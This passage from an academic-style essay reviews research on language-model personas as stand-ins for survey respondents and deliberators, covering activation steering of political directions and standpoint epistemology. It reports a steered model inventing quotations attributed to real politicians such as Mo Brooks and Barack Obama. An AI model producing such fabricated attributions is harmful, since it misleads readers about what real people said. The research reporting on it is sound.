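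The errors are at least as informative. GPT-3's simulated conservatives were more in favor of requiring proof of vaccination for flights and bars than its simulated liberals were. The simple rule that conservatives oppose government requirements would have given the right answer. The simulated conservatives were also more afraid of the virus, as the Ebola precedent would suggest, and their reasons included the idea that China had released it as a weapon.

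Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that this second error could show how history might have gone. They may be right, since the earliest surveys found little partisan division and politicians' statements may have influenced what came later. But if correct forecasts count in the model's favour and wrong ones count as alternative histories, the model can't fail the test. Anyone using the test has to decide in advance which answers would count against the model.

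Later studies have mostly been less strict about timing. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with a 2022 survey but couldn't rule out that the model had seen summaries of the results. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) had four models predict the results of a global survey published in early 2024. Only GPT-4o mini's training data ended before then. For the others, the researchers checked whether the predictions were suspiciously exact and how they changed when the prompt contained different information.

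Other work shows how a model could succeed by extending patterns it has already learned. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell found that GPT-4o reproduced the correlations between people's attitudes on quite different topics. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025), models trained on survey results generalised to new topics, groups and survey waves, but the researchers do not establish why.

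Larger models may not solve this quickly. Feedbagel's *Scaling LLMs Improves Social Simulation Fidelity in Most Cases*, a summary of a study of 85 models, reports that forecasting over time improves more slowly with model size than most other simulation tasks do.

Verasight's poll included a zoning proposal that didn't resemble an old partisan dispute, and GPT-4o-mini's personas got the majority opinion on it wrong. Together with the COVID-19 results, this suggests models can apply a familiar division to new questions but struggle when they have to work out what a proposal means for the people it affects.

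### Changing one consideration

The fourth test is the most direct test of how considerations combine. Researchers need to change something irrelevant as well as the relevant fact, because a persona that reacts to every change will sometimes react correctly by accident.

Participants in Li and colleagues' study rated their support for a policy and then said how various changes would affect that support. For example, they said how they would feel about surveillance cameras if operators kept the footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem. They also rated how much reasons such as privacy mattered to them. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

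People who answered again two weeks later matched their earlier answers 86 percent of the time. Standard models scored between 58 and 69 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest. Always predicting the most common answer scored 58 percent, so some models had learned almost nothing useful about how people would respond.

Further tests with GPT-4o show what its predictions depended on.

| What GPT-4o received | Accuracy on changed opinions |
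| --- | --- |
| Demographic facts only | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 39.3% |
| The person's own interview on another topic | 44.6% |
| The person's own interview on the same topic | 63.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic and don't follow how the person reasons. The second row partly supports this conclusion, since it shows that the model needed details about the right individual. The third row is harder to interpret because someone's thoughts on cameras may reveal little about how they would react to a change in zoning rules, and a human reader might not predict that reaction much better.

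On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49 percent of the time about whether a person's opinion would change, but 89 percent of the time about the direction of a change. It tended to predict no change. In the renter's case, the same error would be to recognise that reserved flats count in favour of the cap but miss that they remove her main objection to it. However, the human answers are also predictions, because participants said how they would react to an imagined change. They might react differently to a real one.

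### Letting personas argue

In a discussion, people hear new considerations from others. If a persona models the reasons behind people's opinions, its opinions should start out roughly the same as those of the people it represents, and change when an argument bears on what those people care about. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in South Korea with six models, including some from 2026.

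The researchers first gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys, each with two possible positions. The main model, GPT-6-sol, missed the real share of support by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. In 110 comparisons between groups, such as older and younger people, the personas differed in the right direction 49 times and in the wrong direction 51 times, with 10 ties, which is no better than chance.

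Many of the real differences were small, so survey noise may explain some of the reversals. But among the 39 differences of more than five points, the personas reversed 19 and matched only 14. The other models did no better overall. In one reversal, 53 percent of real people aged 60 and over chose stronger penalties over voluntary effort to protect the environment, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. Among the personas, the figures were 32 and 39 percent. A stereotype of older people as less concerned about the environment would produce this error, although the study doesn't establish that as the cause.

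The researchers then put personas in groups of six, three on each side, for three rounds of debate. Between 35 and 50 percent changed their position. The personas responded to each other and gave arguments for both sides, so the transcripts looked like real deliberation.

However, in five of the six models, the groups ended about equally divided on average whether or not personas could see what the others had written. Most of the overall movement therefore didn't depend on anyone else's arguments. A one-line reminder of each persona's starting position also sharply reduced the number that changed sides, although it contained no new reason.

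Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real case, a 2017 panel of South Koreans that deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers created 498 personas from real respondents' survey records, which included their political party. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After reading information | After discussion |
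| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Personas, range across six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of the real result, even though the models could correctly state the real panel's recommendation when asked directly. The comparison is imperfect because the real panel spent three days with experts and moderators, while the personas had three short rounds of discussion.

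In a further experiment, each persona read the same argument against its current position, but the researchers varied who had supposedly made it. In every model, fewer personas changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When the prompt attributed it to the persona's own previous turn, 81 to 93 percent changed sides. Some effect of the source is reasonable, since real people also care who is speaking, but an argument doesn't become more relevant to someone's values because they supposedly made it. The personas were mainly staying consistent with the transcript. For the same reason, an answer that follows a persona's written reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning suited that person.

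Simulated groups can also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used recordings of 100 human groups solving the Wason task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Each simulated participant started from the first answer of the person it represented. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 percent ended in full agreement. The simulated versions of these groups did so 85 percent of the time in the model's ordinary mode and 96 percent in its reasoning mode.

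Finding the right answer does not explain why the groups agreed. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99 percent of the groups in reasoning mode reached full agreement, and 74 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The cause of the agreement seems to differ between the modes. In ordinary mode, hiding the other participants' messages reduced full agreement from 87 to 31 percent, so much of the agreement depended on the messages. In reasoning mode, it reduced full agreement only from 100 to 91 percent. Those personas started from different people's answers and mostly reached the same conclusion without seeing each other's messages, as one would expect if a single solver were answering for all of them. This is more likely with a puzzle that has a correct answer than with a question about rent caps. But the people who got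 the puzzle wrong also had reasons for their choices, and a faithful simulation would have had to keep those reasons until someone gave the participant a better one.

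## Looking at what a persona changes inside the model

A persona's stated reasons may have had no effect on its answer, so some researchers study the computation that produced the answer. They need access to the model's internal numbers, which the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish. The researchers therefore use open models, and most of their experiments concern American liberals and conservatives.

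### Finding a concept inside a model

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. We can think of each list as a position in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space. To find the direction from bad to good, researchers record the activations for words such as "good" and "great", subtract those for "bad" and "terrible", and average the differences. They can compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the direction from soft to hard has a high cosine similarity with the direction from bad to good, the model associates being hard with being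 good.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared such directions with how 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. On all 32 scales, the words' positions in two Llama models correlated with people's average ratings. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to just over 0.8.

Researchers can also find a direction with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some label from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model generates text and see what changes, a method called steering.

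Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used both techniques on three open models with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model started writing a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. The best probes ranked politicians they hadn't been fitted to from liberal to conservative, and these rankings correlated at about 0.85 with rankings based on votes in Congress. With randomly shuffled labels, the correlation was about 0.15.

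The prompts contained little besides the politician's name, so the models might simply have memorised the voting scores. But the same probes also ranked news outlets fairly accurately when the models wrote in the outlets' names, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Steering worked less well, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.61 between the strength of the push and how conservative an essay sounded. It had some effect on essays about a 2023 car workers' strike, which took place after one model's training data ended.

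So these models have a general representation of which side a speaker is on. This is not yet evidence of a perspective, because a model that relied entirely on party stereotypes would also need to represent the speaker's party. If a model adopts a perspective, its associations between other concepts should change too.

### How partisan personas change the associations between concepts

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, looked for such changes in Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican, and compared the results with those for no instruction and for an instruction to be a helpful assistant. In each condition they recorded the activations for 9,493 common words and recomputed 33 directions, including good–bad, us–them and soft–hard.

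With no persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad" (r = 0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were nearer "good" with the liberal persona (r = 0.75), and words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" with the conservative persona (r = 0.79). The helpful-assistant instruction produced only a weak association (r = 0.21).

The directions themselves also changed. The table gives some of the cosine similarities between them.

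| Association | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal with "us" | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Liberal with good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Liberal with strong | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| Collective with good | 0.29 | close to 0 |
| Hard with good | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Hard with strong | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Hard with conservative | 0.08 | 0.39 |

These changes rule out one simple account of what a persona prompt does. Suppose it added the same list of numbers, v, to the activations for every word. The difference between "good" and "bad" would then be

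(good + v) − (bad + v) = good − bad

so every direction would stay as it was, and so would the cosine similarities between them. The prompt must therefore affect different words differently. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that a persona is more than a direction added to an otherwise fixed set of representations.

The 33 directions form 528 pairs. For each pair, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the cosine similarity under the conservative persona from the cosine similarity under the liberal persona. They tested eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the differences correlated strongly across models (mean r = 0.84). The personas had little effect in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the opposing associations appeared about halfway through the network.

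They then made the same calculation with human texts, training separate word models on large collections of liberal and conservative writing and speech. These models learn associations only from which words occur near each other. The differences between the two sets of associations also resembled the differences between the personas (mean r = 0.64). Kozlowski and colleagues tentatively suggest that a persona prompt temporarily gives the model associations like those it would have learned by training only on that side's texts.

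The altered associations also predict the effects of steering the model. Kozlowski and colleagues steered Llama along one direction while it rated words on a different scale. For example, they pushed it toward "hard" while it classified a word as more "good" or more "bad". If a persona associates "hard" with "good", this push should also make "good" a more likely answer.

| Cosine similarities used to predict the effects | Liberal persona's judgments | Conservative persona's judgments |
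| --- | --- | --- |
| The persona's own | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant's | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona's | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The figures are correlations between predicted and actual effects. Each persona's own associations predicted the effects best, but the opposite persona's did fairly well, because most associations, such as the one between "lawyer" and "attorney", stay the same whichever persona the model adopts. Where the two personas' associations differed, the effects of steering tended to differ in the same direction (r = 0.69), so the altered associations do somewhat influence the model's judgments. However, the researchers intervened three-quarters of the way through the network, at the last token before the answer, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the associations when it works through a longer problem.

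The persona also shifts which contested statements the model represents as true or acceptable, while uncontroversial ones mostly stay put.

### Amplifying a partisan direction

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a partisan direction without using personas. Tam recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a probe to distinguish Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Given one tweet from each party, the probe would rank the two correctly about 94 percent of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64 percent of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled tweets. Still, as in several of the persona experiments, the model seems to have had information about the parties that it didn't use in its answers.

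Tam then had the model complete 150 prompts, such as "Medicare for All would", while amplifying the direction toward one party or the other. The model described the policy as a fairer and more effective way to provide healthcare when pushed to the left. When pushed to the right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, along with a specific figure for the tax increase.

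Tam could not find a source for the quotation. The model also attributed invented statements to Barack Obama, Anthony Fauci and other real people. Tam argues that the direction must contain information about who speaks for each side, since the model usually chose someone from the correct side.

The results were less consistent than this suggests. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, it made up a warning from Obama against the idea when pushed left, and argued that the idea would be constitutional when pushed right. Tam's follow-up paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), acknowledges that amplification sometimes moved the text in the wrong direction. Removing the partisan direction didn't reliably make the text neutral either.

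The steering also changed the model's answers to some questions that weren't about politics. Asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Asked about the American Dream, it brought up the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered left and a conservative radio show when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan difference.

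*The Neutral Mask* compares a model before and after post-training. The base model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice, while the post-trained model gave a neutral description and a list of positions. Tam also steered both versions along narrower directions, including one for anti-Biden rhetoric. The base model then called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the post-trained model still gave a balanced description.

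Tam concludes that post-training disconnects partisan information from the output without removing it. The narrower directions changed the model's partisan score only about an eighth as much as the full direction did, so stronger steering might have shifted the post-trained model's answers. Either way, its neutral default answers are poor evidence of how much it represents about either party.

### A perspective or a well-organised stereotype

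These results are some of the best evidence that a language model can try on a perspective. On Camp's account, this requires changing how one thinks about many subjects, not just adopting a new list of opinions. The persona prompts named only a nationality, an ideology and a party, yet they changed how the model associated "hard" with "strong" and "collective" with "good". We would not expect this from a model that had only stored the two parties' positions on abortion and taxes. The changes also influenced the model's judgments and depended on the prompt, as we would expect if the perspective belongs to a character and not to the simulator.

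But the largest change by far was in feelings toward the parties themselves. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that this difference is also the easiest to anticipate. Someone who knows little about American politics could still guess that Republicans think well of conservatives.

A simple rule based on party feeling could produce many of the other changes as well. Suppose the conservative persona moves every word toward "good" in proportion to how conservative the word already is:

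new activations = old activations + k × (how conservative the word is) × (the direction toward good)

where k is the strength of the effect, and is negative for the liberal persona. If "hard" is a slightly more conservative word than "soft", the conservative persona will associate "hard" with "good", and with "strong" and "successful" too, since these are also terms of praise. If "collective" is a liberal word, the liberal persona will treat it the same way. The rule would change many of the 528 pairs at once. It would also do so similarly in every model, as long as the models agree about which words are conservative. But it contains only a list of what goes with each party and the idea that one's own party is good.

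The rule doesn't easily explain why the cosine similarity between "hard" and "conservative" was 0.39 under the conservative persona and 0.08 under the liberal one. It would move both toward "good" under one persona and away from it under the other, which should leave them about as close to each other as before. So the model probably represents something about conservatism beyond approval of one's own side. Researchers could estimate how much by removing the good–bad component from every direction and recalculating how well the models agree with each other and with partisan texts.

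Those texts are another weakness. More than half of the words came from news outlets such as MSNBC, Slate, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rest from political podcasts and campaign emails. They do show how each side's own writers and broadcasters talk, so the match is some evidence that the personas reproduce more than an outsider's picture. But most Democrats and Republicans aren't journalists or fundraisers. Campaign emails are written to raise money, often by making readers angry at the other party, and a persona that had absorbed their associations might be much more partisan than the average voter.

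More generally, an organised representation isn't necessarily accurate. Kozlowski and Boutyline note that directions in older word models reproduced gender bias and markers of social class, and that these too showed up as cosine similarities. A stereotype of conservatives as tough, traditional and hostile to the poor is a set of associations that support each other. If a model used this stereotype, its representations would change systematically throughout, and those changes would affect its judgments.

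*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a cruder structure, a direction in the model's activations that distinguished simulated Black, Hispanic and Asian voters from simulated White ones. The researchers added this direction to the activations of 200 simulated Americans. The Democratic share of the vote rose from 58 to 65 percent at the lowest strength, and to 99 percent at four times that strength. A direction that represented these voters' reasons shouldn't make nearly everyone vote the same way. But strong steering also made the model's answers less fluent, so the near-unanimous vote may only mean that the model had stopped working properly.

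On balance, the internal evidence makes it unlikely that a political persona is only a few stock opinions. It doesn't yet favour the view that the language model represents the persona's reasons over the view that it represents an elaborate stereotype. The evidence is also more directly relevant to the trying-on claim than to the reasons claim, because an association between two concepts isn't a reason. Two renters may both associate a rent cap with fairness, yet one may oppose it because she needs a flat to become vacant.

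### How far the results extend

American politics is an unusually easy case because so much of it follows a single left–right line. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that such a line mixes different kinds of political opinion. Their example is France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. In eight open models, they found separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. A National Front voter persona would need to be on the left on economic questions and on the right on others, which would make it a harder test than a "conservative Republican" persona.

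Some research extends beyond the United States. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered models' answers to a political questionnaire in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Nourji (2026) extended ideological probing to the European Parliament. But these studies examine political leanings rather than how a persona rearranges associations, and comparable evidence is lacking for groups such as renters or Catholics.

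We also don't know whether the largest commercial models behave the same way. The agreement among eight models from four families is encouraging, but the largest of them had 70 billion parameters. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiments, steering had a much weaker effect on a 70-billion-parameter model than on one with 3 billion.

Steering is also unreliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains that a steering vector that works on average may have no effect in a particular case, or the opposite of the intended one. Braun's experiments suggest that this happens when a single direction is too simple to capture how the model represents the behaviour.

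Personas may be especially hard to capture by adding a direction to a model's activations. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored slightly higher than prompting at giving a model a personality trait (90.8 against 87.9), but much lower at making it speak as a particular public figure (51.4 against 89.1). Adding a direction can make a model more cheerful, but it apparently can't supply everything the model needs to sound like a particular person. This fits the finding that a persona prompt does more than add one direction.

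### An internal test that could separate the explanations

A better test would begin with ordinary people's associations. Researchers could ask renters to rate words and phrases on a set of scales, and ask homeowners to rate the same items as they think a renter would. They would then measure the same associations inside a model given a renter persona.

| Association | Renters | Homeowners imitating renters | Renter persona |
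| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent cap with "fair" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Landlord with "cruel" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Moving house with "good" | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The first association is uninformative because the renters and their imitators agree on it. On the other two, the persona is 0.35 and 0.25 away from the renters but only 0.05 away from their imitators, which would be good evidence of an outsider's stereotype. However, the test needs a large sample. In the survey that Kozlowski and Boutyline used, about 24 people rated each word on each scale, so splitting them into two groups would leave about a dozen in each.

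If the persona resembled the renters instead, the model might still have learned their associations without their reasons. The second part of the test would therefore change a reason inside the model. Researchers would use two renter personas that are identical except that one plans to move within a year and the other plans to stay. They would first use other personas and unrelated questions to find how the model represents a plan to move. They would then replace this representation in the first persona with the second persona's representation of a plan to stay, without changing the prompt. Andreas and his colleagues similarly changed a model's representation of a full beaker to that of an empty one.

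If the model uses her plan as a reason, she should now object less to both the rent cap and a proposal to offer empty flats to a building's own tenants first. Her view on who pays for repairs should stay the same. If the model instead relies on a stereotype of renters, the replacement should barely change the three answers, while replacing its representation of "renter" should change them all.

As a control, the researchers would also make an equally large change to the model's representation of her taste in music. A positive result would be more informative than a negative one, because if her answers didn't change, the model might have no representation of her reasons, or it might have one that the researchers' method failed to find.

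## Asking what a standpoint requires that a persona may lack

Even if this experiment showed that a renter persona's answers depend on the model's representation of her reasons, it would not settle whether the model has a standpoint. A standpoint is the critical understanding that members of a group work out together from their shared situation, and many real renters lack it.

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, traces the idea to Hegel, who thought the relationship between a master and a slave was easier to understand from the slave's position. Marx and his followers made a similar argument about workers under capitalism, and Hartsock (1983), in *The Feminist Standpoint*, extended it to women. As Tanesini explains the argument in *Standpoint Then and Now*, society depends on women's work in bearing, feeding and raising children, but the arrangement doesn't serve women's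 interests. Women therefore see at first hand how it works and have a motive to understand it, while the people who benefit may have a motive not to. A tribute to Harding in Radical Philosophy (2026) describes standpoint epistemology as still widely taught and debated.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, identify three claims that standpoint theorists generally share. One is the situated knowledge thesis, which holds that what people can know depends partly on their social position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives the example of two people approaching the same building. One sees the entrance. The other, who uses a wheelchair, sees a large flight of stairs and no ramp.

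The achievement thesis distinguishes this kind of perspective from a standpoint, which Hartsock called "achieved rather than obvious". The wheelchair user has her perspective as soon as she arrives. To achieve a standpoint, she and other disabled people would have to compare their experiences, work out why architects keep designing such buildings, and try to change that.

According to the epistemic advantage thesis, people who have achieved a standpoint often understand certain subjects better than others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* notes that many such claims are uncontroversial when limited in scope. For example, car mechanics are better placed than drivers to say what is wrong with a car. A tenants' group may know more than anyone else about how a landlord handles repairs, but that advantage doesn't extend to subjects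 like interest rates.

### Knowledge that began with housework

Harding's main example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who started by asking who does what on an ordinary day. Women did most of the work of caring for bodies, including those of children, the old and the sick, and cleaning the places where people lived and worked. This left men in the ruling groups free to concentrate on abstract work. The better women did this work, the less these men noticed it as work, and scholars came to treat it as part of nature.

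Once Smith had described the arrangement, she could ask why mainly women did this work, and how that affected the economy, the state and the schools. Hundleby describes one result in *Thinking Outside-In*: pupils' success at school depends a great deal on adults who help with homework, provide meals and enforce bedtimes. Much of this work falls to mothers, and how much they can do varies with social class. A researcher who studied only classrooms would miss a major cause of pupils' results.

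Men can check this finding as easily as women can, and Smith's starting point is also open to them. She claims that the questions were much more likely to occur to someone who began from women's lives.

### Objections to standpoint theory

Some critics accuse standpoint theorists of essentialism, the assumption that all women share some nature or experience. Elizabeth Spelman and bell hooks argued that no experience is common to all women, because nobody can neatly separate what happens to her as a woman from what happens to her as, say, a Black woman. Tanesini thinks they were right. Most standpoint theorists responded by accepting that there are many standpoints. For example, Collins (1989) describes a Black women's standpoint in *The Social Construction of Black Feminist Thought*, but adds that not all Black women share or fully recognise it.

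This reply raises another problem, because standpoints can conflict. Long-term tenants may learn from their campaigns that rent caps keep families together, while people looking for a flat may learn that caps keep them out. Harding accepts such conflicts and thinks inquiry should start from several conflicting lives. She points out that historians, negotiators and domestic workers do this regularly.

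But if all knowledge is socially situated, there seems to be no neutral position from which to decide that one standpoint is better than another. Philosophers call this the bias paradox. Kristina Rolin answers that people can compare views without a neutral position, as long as they share some assumptions that nobody currently has reason to doubt. For instance, a landlord and a tenant both have a stake in a dispute over repairs, yet both can accept dated repair requests and plumbers' invoices as evidence.

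Alison Wylie's answer to how anyone could show an advantage seems the most convincing. As Tanesini reports it, researchers have to test empirically, one problem at a time, whether a subordinate group's skills produce more reliable knowledge. They can use ordinary scientific standards, such as fit with the evidence and explanatory power. Wylie and a co-author applied this approach to archaeology, where researchers alert to gender widened the evidence by studying netting, basketry and skeletal remains, and led archaeologists to re-examine established hypotheses.

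Wylie's answer also makes standpoint theory more modest, since it guarantees no group an advantage. Collins likewise rejects the idea that each added layer of oppression gives people a clearer view.

### Applying the theses to a persona

The essentialism debate already raises a problem for persona prompts. Telling a model only to "answer as a woman" assumes a shared outlook among women that standpoint theorists stopped believing in. Even a persona that perfectly matched a random sample of renters would mostly reproduce their perspectives, and it would have a standpoint only as often as renters do.

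The situated knowledge thesis raises the question of where a language model is situated. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that it might have a "view from everywhere". The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race or sex, which nobody can really do. A language model has no class, race or sex of its own, and its training text describes the lives of people in many positions. Neuman offers the idea as a hypothesis to test and doesn't regard models as neutral.

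Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, reply that every model has a position, which comes from the texts its developers collected, the people who rated its answers, the instructions a company added and the current conversation. For example, a filter meant to remove harmful material from C4, a large collection of training text, also removed text in African-American English and LGBTQ text. A persona prompt that describes a new speaker can't restore text that the model never received.

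*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides some evidence for this view. In the study, 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups defined by combinations of identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups, such as white heterosexual men, more positively.

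The average distance between the models' ratings and people's ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which Khan and colleagues calculated from differences within the human data. The models were also less faithful for some groups than for others. The researchers compared fidelity across subgroups with a ratio and treated anything below four-fifths as unequal. All five models fell below that threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

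The study concerns how models characterize these groups, so it doesn't show how well a model would speak as a member of one. Still, a view from everywhere shouldn't be systematically harsher than people are toward the least powerful groups.

The achievement thesis favours personas in one respect, because it allows outsiders to achieve a standpoint. Harding notes that Hegel wasn't a slave and Marx wasn't a factory worker, and she credits John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass with original feminist insights. So the fact that a language model has never rented a flat doesn't prove that it can't achieve a tenant's standpoint.

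The other consequence is that outsiders have to do a lot of work. Fazelpour and Fleisher think outsiders must take part in inquiry with members of the group and gain some experience of resisting the oppression in question. Harding gives a longer list of requirements.

| What Harding asks of outsiders | Whether a persona-prompted model meets it |
| --- | --- |
| Learn the group's history, achievements and hopes | Largely, where members have written about them |
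| Listen attentively to members | Only if members take part in the conversation |
| Examine the institutions that disadvantage the group | It can write such criticism, often by repeating members' own |
| Examine one's own part in the disadvantage | It can describe faults in its training, but may not be able to correct them |
| Take risks for the group's causes | No, since it has nothing to risk |

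A prompt such as "you are a 34-year-old renter in Chicago" supplies none of this. At most, it brings out what the model has already learned. If a standpoint has to be achieved, as the theory holds, the prompt doesn't give the persona one.

The epistemic advantage thesis is easier to test. Harding says that marginalised lives provide the problems and the research agendas, while the answers often lie elsewhere, so the test is whether a renter persona produces useful questions that others miss. Suppose forty tenants complain about different things, such as a boiler, a lock or damp. By comparing dates, they discover that the landlord stops doing repairs six months before each lease ends, so that people move out and he can raise the rent. Before the tenants publish their finding, researchers could give the forty complaints to a renter persona and check whether it produces a question about when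 the leases end. They should also give the complaints to the same model without a persona. If both versions produce the question, the model is good at finding patterns, but the renter persona has added nothing.

### The case that a model has learned a standpoint by reading

A defender of personas can object that how knowledge was gained doesn't matter to the person using it. An explorer may risk her life to map a coast, but the map works just as well for someone who buys it in a shop. Perhaps a model can acquire a standpoint in the same way.

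Much of what liberation movements have worked out is now in writing. Hundleby's examples include the concepts of sexual harassment, marital rape and the "double shift" of paid work followed by housework. So is testimony from the movements' members. Collins's article quotes domestic workers and a mill worker at length, and a model can train on more such testimony than any one member could read. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* acknowledges that men can learn from women's testimony what women learn from experience, and vice versa.

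A model might even share some of the advantages that standpoint theorists attribute to marginalised people, such as double vision. The *Internet Encyclopedia* explains that Māori people had to learn English to survive colonisation, while the colonisers had no need to learn Māori, so only the colonised could understand both worlds. *Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) makes a related argument about Black women in universities. A language model has learned how both landlords and tenants talk. It also owns no property, so it lacks a landlord's motive for overlooking what tenants say.

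Hundleby even allows that people can benefit from a standpoint they did not fight for. A woman who becomes a scientist because earlier feminists opened the profession may see things from a feminist standpoint without considering herself a feminist. Hundleby, following other philosophers, calls this epistemic luck. A similar kind of luck could apply to a model trained on the results of other people's struggles.

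This is a strong argument about the content of a standpoint. It means a persona could explain a tenants' group's analysis correctly and apply it to a new lease, which would help a tenant who has never met the group. But Neuman warns against accepting fluent text as proof. He thinks a persona should be treated as a serious simulation only if it reproduces a group's trade-offs, internal disagreements and reactions to conflicting interests, rather than just copying its vocabulary and matching its average survey answers. He suggests testing people whose identities pull in different directions, such as wealthy women or poor conservatives. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's results are discouraging here, since their models, when given combined identities, mostly used one label and neglected the other.

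### What reading may leave out

Training text isn't a fair sample of what people know. Neuman points out that literate, affluent and well-connected people produce and preserve more documents, and that marginalised groups are often described by outsiders. Wang and colleagues blamed such descriptions for personas that sound like outsiders. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) adds that AI tools pass over work that isn't in English, isn't well indexed or isn't text.

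Collins distinguishes the everyday knowledge that members of a group take for granted from the specialised thought of the group's experts. She argues that powerful groups have had an interest in suppressing both, and have controlled the schools, publishers and universities that decide what counts as knowledge. A model may therefore have learned a good deal of published Black feminist theory but much less of what the women Collins quotes told each other at work.

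This objection is serious but has limits. Developers can add first-person testimony to the training text, as Neuman suggests. He also thinks that a minority view with a coherent and influential literature could affect a model more than a common but poorly expressed opinion. If he is right, models should do better on the standpoints of groups with a large literature, such as American feminists, than on those of groups like undocumented tenants who avoid leaving records.

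A harder problem is that some experiences have no shared name yet. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls the resulting disadvantage hermeneutical injustice. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept making unwanted advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened and gave personal reasons for leaving. The authorities turned her down. She later met other women with similar stories, and together they settled on the name "sexual harassment".

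A language model trained on everything published before that meeting would have had plenty of text about office flirtation and oversensitive secretaries, much of it by men. It would have had few accounts like Wood's, because women had little reason to publish something embarrassing that they couldn't name. The model might have been able to form the concept if given the women's stories, but the women first had to trust each other enough to tell them.

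A model trained today has the concept of sexual harassment, but like the earlier model, it lacks concepts for whatever people now find hard to describe. High persona fidelity wouldn't reveal this gap, because survey questions also rely on existing concepts. If Wood had filled in a job satisfaction questionnaire in the week she resigned, a persona could have matched her answers perfectly, and neither set of answers would have mentioned the harassment that made her resign.

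Third, reading may not provide a stake in the outcome. Collins tells the story of Annie Adams, a Black woman who worked in a segregated mill in the American South and had to clean toilets she wasn't allowed to use. She asked her boss what the difference was, if she could go in to clean them, and eventually started using them.

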